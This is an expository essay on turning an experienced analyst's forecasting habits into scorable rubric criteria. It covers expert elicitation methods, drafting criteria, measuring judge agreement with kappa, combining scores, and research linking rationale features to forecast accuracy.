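The experts answer calibration questions whose answers the researcher knows but they do not. For each quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below them. If an expert's probabilities are right, over many questions about 5% of the true values will fall below her low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

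Suppose the experienced analyst and her colleague estimate how many days each of ten past agreements took to get through parliament, on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each person repeats the same three values for all ten agreements.

| | Experienced analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high values | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
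| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Weight | 99% | 1% |

The calibration score starts from the distance between the observed shares s and the expected shares p, which is the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals. For the experienced analyst, this distance is 0.044, and multiplying it by twice the number of questions gives 0.89. A chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom then gives the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is 83% for her and 0.2% for her colleague, whose ranges missed the true value six times out of ten.

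Narrower ranges earn a higher information score. The score is the sum of p × ln(p/r), where r is the share of the scale that each interval covers, averaged over the questions. The second analyst's ranges are much narrower, so his information score is five times as high, but that cannot make up for a calibration score hundreds of times lower. The model can also give zero weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. It uses these weights to combine the experts' probability distributions on the questions whose answers nobody knows.

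Delphi, which *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) lists as a popular way to elicit expert knowledge, gives experts feedback instead of testing them. Panel members answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first write down their judgments privately. A facilitator then leads a discussion in which they agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them all.

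These procedures are designed to produce good probabilities rather than to describe how anyone reached them. The classical model can give the experienced analyst 99% of the weight without recording that she looks for a bill. Delphi and SHELF panels do exchange reasons, but mainly to improve the numbers. Rubric writers could still borrow from these procedures by testing candidates on questions with known answers before interviewing them for months, and by collecting each expert's criteria privately before a group discussion, where the most confident speaker's view may prevail.

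### Dividing the work with a language model

In several recent projects, experts supply comments or corrections and a language model does much of the writing. *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment*, by Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri at Amazon, describes a four-phase procedure for grading AI-written training courses. The team first interviews experts and collects their criticisms of existing material. A model then turns each theme in those criticisms into a definition, a scoring scale and examples, and another model call applies the scale. Finally, the experts score the same material so that the team can find disagreements and revise the wording.

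Reviewers' criticisms are a good source because they concern particular passages. Reviewers can mark a phrase, explain what is wrong with it and suggest a replacement. Forecasters could do the same with old rationales, and might find it easier than describing good reasoning in general.

The first results show why the last phase is necessary. On 13 pieces of course material with 60 expert ratings, the model's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.31 and were slightly higher. Choma and colleagues treat this as a starting point for revision. A low correlation alone cannot show whether the experts left something out, the model described their standards badly, or the model applied a good description badly.

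In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) wanted criteria for the reports that security analysts write after a possible cyberattack. Most of the organizations they contacted had no formal criteria. They used 13 public guidelines to draw up a list of what a report should contain. They then interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organizations for 30 to 60 minutes each and worked the resulting 337 comments into a checklist. Security staff reviewed the draft, and several of the researchers tried it on sample reports. Their grading system, MESSALA, uses a language model to apply the finished checklist.

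The researchers stopped interviewing because no new themes appeared after the fourteenth interview. There were 15 participants, so only one interview added nothing, which is weak evidence that the list of themes was complete. Even a long run of such interviews would show only that people had run out of things to say.

In finance, *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent and a benchmark, FinanceGym, for grading the agent's reports. A language model wrote the questions and rubrics with input from practitioners. Outside professionals then checked 500 questions and their rubrics, spending about 1.2 hours on each. They rated whether each question was clear and answerable and whether each criterion was feasible. Of the 500 questions, 411 (82%) passed, and the released set has 400 questions with 2,464 criteria. The professionals found most of the material usable,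 but nobody asked them to reconstruct their own methods, so the pass rate does not show that the criteria describe how a good analyst works.

FinanceGym also evaluates both process and outcome. Some criteria check for facts that the agent could have found before a cutoff date, while others check whether the report predicted later developments. The judge is given evidence from after the cutoff, so its grading is not blind to the outcome. FinanceHarness earned 46% of the available points for the earlier facts and 12% for the later developments.

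*FinAutoRubric* (2026) involves experts earlier, having them write general guidance that applies to many tasks. AI agents use this guidance to write and check a rubric for each new question, and they pass any rubric that fails the check to a person. Grades from these rubrics followed expert scoring as closely as those from the best competing generator, and analysts preferred the rubrics in a blind review. This approach lets experts cover more questions in the same time, but a mistake in the guidance can affect every rubric based on it.

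### Reading a method from an analyst's reports

Many analysts have already explained their thinking in writing, and a language model can read far more of their reports than an interviewer could discuss with them. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, had a model answer ten fixed questions about each of 41,640 stock reports from one brokerage. The model scored the analyst's view of matters such as revenue growth, valuation and regulation from −3 to +3, and supported each score with a quotation or paraphrase.

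If a report did not discuss a topic, the model left the score blank instead of entering zero. About 65% of the reports did not discuss dividends or share buybacks. An analyst who omits the subject may have considered it and found nothing important, or may never have thought about it, and readers cannot tell which from the report.

The scores slightly improved predictions of how the brokerage would next change its target price, the share price it expects. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, adding the scores to the current target price change and the company's sector raised the result from 0.621 to 0.640 for increases and from 0.579 to 0.612 for cuts. This suggests that the text contains opinions not yet reflected in the numbers. But the test predicted the brokerage's own behaviour, so it doesn't show whether those opinions were right. The ten questions also record what the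 analyst thinks about each topic, but not how she reached that view.

*Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words* (Ke, 2024) gets closer to the reasoning by using a model to separate the facts in analysts' reports from their opinions about the future. From more than 1.1 million reports, Ke finds that analysts pay more attention to profitability in booms and to debt and the wider economy in recessions. Few analysts might mention this shift in an interview, and it shows only when many reports are compared. The text of the reports also predicts errors in the analysts' earnings forecasts, so the methods they commonly use are not always good ones.

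Ke argues that the reports are reliable evidence of what analysts believe, because US rules require analysts to state their true opinions and investors often value the written analysis more than the numbers. That is a reasonable argument that analysts don't lie, but an honest report can still be selective. It contains the reasons the analyst chose to give clients after she had reached a view. She might write a page about the missing budget line and leave out the tone of a phone call that first made her suspicious. If she considered five similar agreements but mentioned only one, a model would miss the other four comparisons.

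Reports can also appear more thorough without their forecasts improving. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, used a language model to list the information sources, topics and analytical methods in 46,853 reports on US companies. After the data provider FactSet added an AI assistant in December 2023, reports that cited FactSet had 26% more sources, 24% broader coverage and 21% more methods than would otherwise have been expected. Their forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts, mainly among analysts with heavy workloads. Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not which analysts used the assistant. A rubric that treated more sources and methods as a sign of careful work would have given these reports higher scores.

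## From a described habit to a scorable criterion

After the interviews and the reading, a researcher may be able to state the experienced analyst's habit in one sentence, such as "She discounts official statements until a legal or budgetary step follows." That sentence doesn't specify what counts as a step, how a forecaster shows that she looked for one, or what to do if no official has spoken. Filling these gaps takes several drafts. It helps to test each draft on two rationales, one that follows the analyst's method and one that only sounds as if it does.

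### Drafting the criterion

A first draft of the criterion might be ordinary advice, such as "The forecaster treats official statements with appropriate caution." The analyst's rationale meets it: "Ministers call the deal close, but there is no bill in parliament and no money in the budget. 20%." But so does this one: "Officials often have reasons to sound optimistic, so their claims deserve caution. 20%." The second forecaster checked nothing and could use the same sentence in a forecast about any government.

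The second draft describes behaviour that a reader can see on the page: "The forecaster states whether a legal or budgetary step has followed the announcement." The empty warning about optimistic officials now fails. But a forecaster can still pass by mentioning the right evidence and then ignoring it, as in "There is no bill or budget line yet, but ministers sound confident. 90%."

The third draft therefore gives 1 for noticing whether a step has followed and 2 for also using this in the forecast, with no points for the forecast number itself. Each score needs an anchor, a description or example that fixes its meaning. The draft also has to define a step. If the analyst counts only a bill that has reached parliament or money in a published budget, the definition has to say so.

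A forecaster can still bluff, though. "Parliament hasn't moved on this, so I'm at 20%" would score 2 even if the forecaster was guessing. The fourth draft requires the forecaster to write where and when she looked, and the judge to quote the words that earned the score. A judge who sees only the text still can't tell whether she looked. If the forecaster is an AI agent, the judge can find out from a log of its searches.

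Under this stricter wording, the analyst's original rationale scores only 1 because she gave no date. Forecasters who know the criterion in advance can easily add a date, but a researcher who applies the criterion to old rationales will mark experts down for being brief.

The fifth draft adds a "not applicable" case. Some agreements need neither legislation nor money before signature, and sometimes no official has commented. A score of 0 would then penalize the forecaster for the question she was asked. Someone should use the question alone to decide whether the criterion applies, before the judge reads any rationale. Otherwise a forecaster could avoid the criterion by not mentioning the subject.

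In the final draft, the judge receives the question, the forecast date and the rationale, but not the outcome, later comments or a search tool. A language model's training data might still show that the government signed, so questions that resolved after that data ends are safer.

| Score | What the forecaster does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes the announcement as settling the matter, or never considers legal and budgetary steps | "Ministers call the deal close, so 90%." |
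| 1 | Reports whether a step has followed, but gives no place and date or does not use it in the forecast | "No bill or budget line yet, but ministers sound confident. 90%." |
| 2 | Reports whether a step has followed, gives the place and date, and explains the effect on the forecast | "Parliament's list of bills on 3 March has nothing on the deal, and neither does this year's budget, so I went from 50% to 20%." |
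| Not applicable | No official had commented by the forecast date, or the signature needs no such step | |

The criterion is still specific to governments. Rewording it as "the forecaster separates what someone has announced from what they have done" would extend it to product launches and company mergers. General criteria let a researcher compare forecasters across many questions and check the criteria against a large archive, but specific ones are easier to judge because they name the evidence. A compromise is to keep the general criterion and add a short list of what counts as action for each type of question.

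### Agreement between judges

A criterion is reliable if different judges, or the same judge on different occasions, give the same rationale the same score. The obvious measure is how often two judges agree, but they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose two judges apply two pass-or-fail criteria to the same 100 rationales.

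| | Mentions an official source | States whether a step has followed |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass it | 70 | 40 |
| Only the first judge passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second judge passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Both judges fail it | 10 | 40 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 68% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.60 |

For the first criterion, each judge passes 80 rationales. If they did this at random, both would pass a rationale 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time. The judges agree equally often on both criteria, but most of their agreement on the first could come from passing most rationales.

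Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models apply yes-or-no criteria to research reports that AI systems had written. The models agreed 78.5% of the time (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on about 28% of the criteria involving critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those asking for lists or detail. That is discouraging for forecasting rubrics, because their criteria largely involve critical analysis.

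For graded scores, a weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a disagreement between 0 and 2 counts four times as much as one between 1 and 2.

Yes-or-no criteria aren't necessarily more reliable than graded ones. In another test by Rao and Callison-Burch, using 100 artificial chatbot conversations, a judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion and only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded criteria. But it was within one level of the reference label on 85% to 93% of the graded labels, and one graded criterion had the highest kappa of all. Because the only yes-or-no criterion concerned factual accuracy, the test can't separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the subject. The analyst's criterion could use either format, since two yes-or-no questions, one about noticing the missing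 bill and one about using it, would carry much the same information as her three levels.

### Combining the scores

Most rubrics combine criteria with a weighted sum:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Each v is the score on one criterion, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and each w is that criterion's weight. Suppose separating announcements from action has a weight of 3, using a base rate has a weight of 2, and giving a number that follows from the argument has a weight of 1. A rationale that earns half marks on the first and full marks on the others scores (1.5 + 2 + 1) ÷ 6 = 0.75. If the rubric also gives inventing a source a weight of −3, and the forecaster invented one, the score falls to 0.25.

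The treatment of missing scores can matter as much as the weights. If the first criterion does not apply, leaving it out gives the same forecaster a score of 3 ÷ 3 = 1, while counting it as zero gives 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. In Rao and Callison-Burch's software, a judge can answer "cannot assess", and the user must choose in advance which rule to apply to missing scores.

The analyst could state the weights herself, or she could give many rationales an overall grade and use judgment analysis to infer the weights from her grades. Rao and Callison-Burch recovered missing weights this way from the total marks that teaching assistants had given chemistry exams. For three of the four questions, the weights accounted for at least 98.5% of the variance in the marks. The assistants had graded against a list of criteria, so grades based on an analyst's overall impression would probably be harder to fit.

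A sum also lets strengths make up for any fault. A forecaster who invents a source could still get a respectable score by doing everything else well. A disqualifying condition prevents this by capping the total. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) uses such caps to grade stock reports as poor, fair, good or excellent. If a report has no quantified scenarios for its main assumptions, for example, its assumptions can be rated no higher than "fair". But a single mistake by the judge can then decide the grade, so caps are best kept for faults that judges identify reliably.

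A different approach borrows from the statistics of exams. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat each pass or fail as evidence about one underlying quality, z:

probability of passing = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The discrimination a determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. The method finds the quality z that best explains a response's pattern of passes and fails, starting from the assumption that most responses are close to average.

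Suppose two criteria both have a difficulty of 0, but "states whether a step has followed" has a discrimination of 2 and "mentions an official source" has a discrimination of 0.5. An equally weighted sum gives 0.5 to a rationale that passes either one alone. If quality follows a standard normal distribution, the item-response method gives 0.36 to a rationale that passes only the first and −0.36 to one that passes only the second.

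Yazdani and colleagues tested the method by hiding one verdict and predicting it from the others. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the method reached 79.5%, compared with 69.3% for averaging the other verdicts. A version that gave every criterion the same discrimination reached 79.4%, so difficulty accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

The model assumes that every criterion reflects the same quality. This may not hold for forecasters, who can handle sources carefully and still be poor at turning evidence into probabilities. Discrimination also depends on how the verdicts relate to one another, not to outcomes, so a criterion could gain a lot of influence because its verdicts match those from the rest of the rubric, even if nothing in the rubric is related to accuracy.

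### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric at once

Rao and Callison-Burch ask the judge about each criterion in a separate request to prevent the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on the others. With ten criteria, this takes ten requests for every rationale.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organization RAND, 2026) compared five automated grading methods on expert-graded essays, two sets of biology tasks and a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. A single rubric reduced average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches, and automatic methods for improving the prompt often added noise or overfitted. In several cases the single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert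 human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost, but that comparison came from a small pilot.

Dev and colleagues measured how closely each method matched the experts' scores. A forecasting rubric also has to show which part of the reasoning went wrong. A judge that reads the whole rubric at once can do this if it returns a score for every criterion. For a short rubric like the analyst's, a single request is a sensible starting point. Separate requests for each criterion are worth the expense only if their scores agree better with human graders' scores on a sample.

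### Rubrics already in use

US intelligence agencies have a rubric for analysts' reports. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out nine standards of analytic tradecraft, such as describing sources properly, expressing uncertainty, separating information from assumptions and considering alternatives. A rating scale from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, last revised in 2015, scores reports on eight of them from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) and uses separate labels for the ninth, accuracy. Two raters agree on the scores and a third checks them.

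The scale reflects decades of experience, but several of its standards have the same faults as the early drafts of the trade-agreement criterion. One standard covers sources, data and methods together, so a rater must give a single score to a report that describes its sources carefully but omits its methods. Other standards overlap. Inferring the best explanation for some evidence requires weighing the alternatives, so an analyst who neglects them can lose points under both "alternatives" and "logical argumentation". The scale also has no rule for combining ratings into an overall score, and adding them up would make good charts count as much as good logic. Mark Burgman, who has studied the scale, argues for rules instead of sums. For example, a rule might allow an overall rating of excellent only if the report's logic is excellent and its other ratings are at least good.

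Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, found that agreement was poor when individuals used the scale alone but reasonable when the researchers combined the ratings of three people working independently. Combining ratings cancels some of each person's random error, but it cannot remove a habit that all the raters share, such as the box-ticking that raters in this study felt the scale encouraged. For example, a rater might check that a report separates facts from assumptions without working out whether it does so correctly. In a separate study by the same group, ratings from the scale were broadly in line with the researchers' own assessments of quality. Neither study shows how the scale performs inside the agencies.

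Box-ticking is also a risk with the six yes-or-no behaviours in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, by Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026). A language model checks whether a forecaster:

- refers to a base rate
- describes the problem in statistical terms
- assumes some model of change over time
- links evidence to the outcome
- combines several factors into a probability
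- revises an intermediate estimate

The judge has instructions to be strict and literal. After the researchers trained a model on the outcomes of past forecasts, its average score rose from 2.76 to 5.17 out of 6.

Turtel and colleagues warn that these scores measure whether a behaviour is present, not whether it is correct. In one of their examples, the trained model estimated the chance of a sharp rise in an index of supply disruptions. It first got about 35% by assuming that last month's increase would repeat, then about 16% by assuming no expected change, and settled on 30%. The reasoning meets the criteria for using a statistical model and revising an estimate, whichever assumption is better. Such shocks occurred in only 14.9% of the training questions, which gives some reason to doubt the final estimate.

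Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark built on prediction markets, evaluates reasoning on broader dimensions. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) score models' reasoning from 1 to 5 on their choice of sources, the evidence they extract, how they combine it, how well the prediction follows from the reasoning, and how they recognize uncertainty. The models differed most in how they combined evidence and in whether their predictions followed from their reasoning.

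People scored 170 of the same predictions without seeing the judge's scores. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.42 points on average, and more than 94% were within one point. Two judges who each picked 3 or 4 at random would get similar results, differing by 0.5 points on average and never by more than one. The agreement is probably better than this comparison suggests, because the real scores varied more, with the models' averages ranging from about 2.3 to 4.1. Kappa would be a clearer measure because it corrects for chance agreement.

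The stock-report rubric by Haque and colleagues has the most detailed anchors of the four. For analytical depth, a "fair" report might mention that a bank's interest income rose because of higher yields. A "good" one might estimate that a one-point rate cut would reduce earnings per share by about 5%. An "excellent" one adds several quantified scenarios and explains what they mean for investors. The judge must support its grade with three to six short quotations. A similar anchor for the trade agreement could reward a forecaster for writing that she would change her forecast to 50% if a bill reached parliament by May.

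Even with this much guidance, agreement with experts depended heavily on which model was the judge. Eight experts graded a sample of AI-written reports using the same instructions as the models. GPT-5's grading matched theirs on 80% of report pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4's on 31%. Reliability therefore depends on both the rubric and the judge, and anyone who replaces the judge with a newer model needs to measure it again.

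### Letting a model write the criteria

Writing criteria this carefully takes time, and question-specific rubrics require it again for every question. Having a language model write them could save this time, and *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers to users' requests, favouring difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. Human experts wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each request. Language models then chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four of the seven models.

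| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The gap between human-written and model-written rubrics was about 27 points for most of the models. Having the models write more rubrics did not close it. With Gemini 3 Flash, going from two human-written criteria to eight raised accuracy from 75% to 85%, while extra model-written rubrics made almost no difference.

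The model-written criteria often checked the wrong things. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so an answer that invented a 3% rate scored higher than one that asked for the rate. A model-written rubric for the trade agreement could go wrong in the same way if it checked that the forecaster quoted ministers accurately but had no criterion about a bill.

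Some of the gap may exist because people also decided which answers were better, and human criteria are likely to reflect human preferences. Newer models may write better rubrics, but the gap was similar for the weak and strong models tested, so greater general ability had done little to close it.

Even with human criteria, accuracy levelled off near 85%. Some pairs were ambiguous, and the judges also misapplied good criteria. In one case, a judge noted that both answers failed an essential requirement, then chose one of them because it met four criteria out of five. It is therefore safer to have the judge return only the individual verdicts and let ordinary software apply the weights and caps.

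### Criteria that change during grading

The experts who wrote the human criteria for Zhang and colleagues did not see the answers first, so they could not tailor the criteria to an answer they liked. People who grade real answers, however, tend to keep revising their criteria, because they work out what those criteria are partly by grading. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after studying nine practitioners who used a tool for building automatic graders.

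We should expect this if some of the method is tacit. The analyst might read a rationale whose author noticed that the government had reassigned its chief negotiator. She would see at once that this is as informative as a missing budget line, although she never mentioned staffing in an interview. Other rationales expose loopholes, as the bluff about parliament did.

Knowing the outcomes could bias these revisions, so the analyst should revise the criteria on one batch of rationales with the outcomes hidden, finalize the wording, and measure agreement on a fresh batch. Any rationale that she or the judge scored under the old wording needs a new score.

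## Whether the criteria track accuracy

Once the rubric's wording is settled, a researcher can use it to score old forecasts whose outcomes are known and check whether the more accurate forecasts scored higher. Even if they did, that wouldn't show that forecasters would improve by following the rubric, which is harder to establish.

### One habit, measured by its vocabulary

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) reports an early large test of one habit, the use of a comparison class, which is a group of similar past events from which a forecaster can take a base rate. The paper gives the example of a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch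 of this kind was in 2017, which is at least the beginning of a base rate.

The researchers collected 100 pairs of rationales, each with one that used a comparison class and one that didn't, and trained a program to tell them apart by their words. The most informative words included "last", "average" and "month". They used the program to score forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, which won the US tournament of 2011 to 2015, and averaged each person's scores over a year. Across 1,948 yearly averages, the correlation with accuracy was 0.32. In a later tournament with 485 paid online workers, it was 0.18.

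In the final year of the first tournament, forecasters also ticked a box to say whether they had used a comparison class. These self-reports correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's scores. The two measures correlated with each other at only 0.29. As in the interview studies, what people wrote while forecasting was more informative than what they said about their method.

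### Sixty markers in six families

A program that only matches words may give credit for "last year's average" even if the forecaster doesn't use the figure. A language model can take meaning into account. In their 2026 study, Karvetski and colleagues, a largely different team with the same lead author, described sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers. They drew on tournament training, earlier research on forecasting and the psychology of judgment. They predicted whether each marker would be associated with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or neither.

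| Family | Examples expected to go with accuracy | Examples expected to go with error |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and emotion | None | Confirmation bias, extreme confidence, gut feeling |
| Analytical reasoning | Statistical reasoning, analogies, scenarios | None |
| Alignment and discipline | A number that matches the argument, attention to the time left | A number that contradicts the argument |
| Evidential sourcing | News or data, a teammate's insight | None |
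| Integrative reasoning and cognitive framing | Mostly verifiable facts, concrete reasoning | Vague generalities, abstract reasoning |
| Attitude and uncertainty management | Open-mindedness towards contrary evidence | Guessing, complaining that the situation is too complex |

For each forecast, GPT-4o scored all sixty markers in one request, based on the question, the forecast and the rationale. A score of 0 meant no evidence of the pattern, 1 meant partial or mixed evidence, and 2 meant clear evidence. The scoring cost about $400 in total. The researchers kept only the first rationale each person wrote on a yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 of the original 424,764 rationales. Much of what they removed was stock text, such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appeared more than 37,000 times.

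They combined the scores into one number with LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the weights and sets the least useful ones to zero. For single forecasts, they fitted the weights on four fifths of the questions and applied them to the remaining fifth, repeating this to cover every question. The weights for a rationale therefore never depended on how its own question turned out. They also preregistered the data filters, the method and the main comparison, with older text analysis. That comparison used 122 features, including word-counting dictionaries and the comparison-class program.

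| Correlation with accuracy | Markers | Older text analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (55,463) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Forecasters over a season (1,770) | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Here, a single forecast's accuracy is the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's, using the median of the previous 11 forecasts as the crowd's forecast. The figures for forecasters cover people who wrote at least ten usable rationales in a season.

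Most markers were also related to accuracy in the expected direction. Among those with a clear relation, this was true of 21 of 23 for single forecasts and 34 of 36 for forecasters. Including the markers with little or no relation lowered the share to 80%.

### What the weights can and cannot say

Consistency between a forecast and its own argument received the largest positive weight, both for single forecasts and for forecasters. The largest negative weight went to extreme confidence for single forecasts and to oversimplification for forecasters. Attention to the time remaining and agreement with a teammate were also associated with accuracy.

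Copying these weights directly into a rubric would be a mistake, because forecasters who took them as advice would start calling things impossible. The model penalized extreme confidence but rewarded calling an outcome inevitable or impossible, although the two descriptions are nearly the same. It may have separated justified certainty (parliament is not sitting, so the bill cannot pass) from bluster, or it may have split one signal between two overlapping cues, as regressions often do.

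Ten markers were excluded because they appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. They include breaking a problem into parts, testing how much the answer depends on an assumption, and disagreeing with a teammate. They also include assessing the credibility of a source, which is the marker closest to the experienced analyst's habit of discounting official statements. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether that habit works. A method too rare to test in this kind of archive can still be valuable to the few people who use it.

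### Changing the judge or the prompt

When Karvetski and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same rationales, the correlation fell to 0.15 for single forecasts and rose to 0.54 for forecasters. The two models agreed reasonably well overall (kappa of 0.59) and closely on whether a rationale used opinion polls or statistics, but kappa was below 0.20 on a few markers. A composite score can still be useful when some of its markers are unreliable, but feedback to a forecaster about one of those markers would be much harder to defend.

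Small changes to the prompt, such as shuffling the markers or changing the output format, left 82% to 95% of GPT-4o's scores unchanged. Scoring each marker in a separate request left only 60% unchanged, and GPT-4o marked 497 of 500 rationales as showing clear evidence that the forecast contradicted the argument. Including the opposite marker in the same prompt had apparently prevented this. A marker that fits almost every rationale cannot separate good forecasts from bad ones, which is another reason to start by scoring all the markers in a single request.

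### Why correlations for single forecasts are low

Even a perfect judge of reasoning would often achieve a correlation little higher than 0.19 on single forecasts. Suppose that every event has a true chance of 20% and the crowd always forecasts 30%. Half of the individual forecasts are good, at 20%, and the other half are weak, at 40%. The judge can always tell the good forecasts from the weak ones by reading the rationales. The table shows the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so a positive number means that the forecaster beat the crowd.

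| | Event happens (1 time in 5) | Event does not happen (4 times in 5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good forecast, 20% | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Weak forecast, 40% | 0.13 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

The two averages are 0.04 apart, so each is 0.02 from the midpoint. Luck moves the individual results much more than that, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in each row. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the results is therefore:

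0.02 ÷ √(0.02² + 0.08²) = 0.24

If the judge instead rates each forecaster on ten independent questions, averaging reduces the standard deviation due to luck to 0.08 ÷ √10, or about 0.025. The correlation rises to 0.62, although the judge is no better than before. The same effect explains much of the difference between 0.19 and 0.51 in the real data.

The ceiling depends on how bad the weak forecasts are. If they were 90%, like the second analyst's forecast on the trade agreement, the perfect judge would reach 0.58 on single forecasts. So 0.19 is not a measure of how close the markers come to the best possible result. Comparing the markers with other predictors on the same forecasts is more informative.

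### Better at finding weak forecasts

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by their composite score. Average accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third lowest. It rose by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and by 0.02 within the top three. For forecasters, the improvement continued further up the scale but was still largest in the bottom third.

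This makes sense if bad reasoning is easier to recognize in a written rationale than excellent reasoning. A rationale that relies on a hunch, or argues for one outcome and then forecasts the other, has a visible fault. Two competent rationales may cite the same facts and base rate and differ only in how well the forecasters judged what was unusual about the case. The best forecasters also tend to give similar probabilities, which leaves smaller differences in accuracy for any score to detect.

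The asymmetry limits what a manager can do with the scores. The researchers took the first thirty forecasts on each question and tested whether keeping only the ten or twenty highest-scoring would improve the combined forecast. Choosing forecasts by each rationale's score helped little, especially when the researchers took the median, which already ignores most outliers. Choosing forecasters by their average score over the season worked better.

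### Compared with a track record

The researchers also compared the markers with other information a manager might have. They fitted the weights on one season and tested them on the next. The table averages the correlations over three pairs of seasons.

| Predictor | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
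| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text analysis | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Length of rationale | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The accuracy measure in the right-hand column also rewards people for answering more questions, which probably makes the predictors that reflect effort look stronger. Even so, a track record is clearly the best guide to who will forecast well. The markers need only a written rationale, so they are most useful when there is no track record, as is usual with a new analyst, a new AI system or a question that will take ten years to resolve.

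### Human readers and length

During the final season, forecasters on a separate platform read some of the rationales and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. They used CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist from the Good Judgment Project's training. CHAMPS stands for comparison classes, hunting for the right information, adjusting forecasts as evidence changes, mathematical models, post-mortems on errors, and selective attention to where effort is worthwhile. KNOW covers key players, norms and protocols, other perspectives, and wildcards.

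For 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings, the average human rating had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with 0.23 for the markers. Human ratings were much better at identifying good forecasters than accurate forecasts. Their correlation for forecasters was 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the markers, and chance could explain that gap.

The readers favored many features associated with accuracy, including facts and concrete detail, but they gave far too much credit for length. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length had almost no relation to a forecast's accuracy. They also barely penalized extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast. Individual readers often disagreed (their average kappa was 0.24), but each rationale had about 11 ratings on average, so their shared preference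 for length is probably a bigger problem than their disagreement.

The readers saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. The readers therefore could not assess the most heavily weighted marker, which was whether the probability fit the argument. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4o and the readers the same information.

### New questions

Hindsight may also have skewed the tournament results. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, long after those questions had resolved, so the data may have included the outcomes. If an event had happened, GPT-4o might therefore have rated an argument that it wouldn't happen as simplistic.

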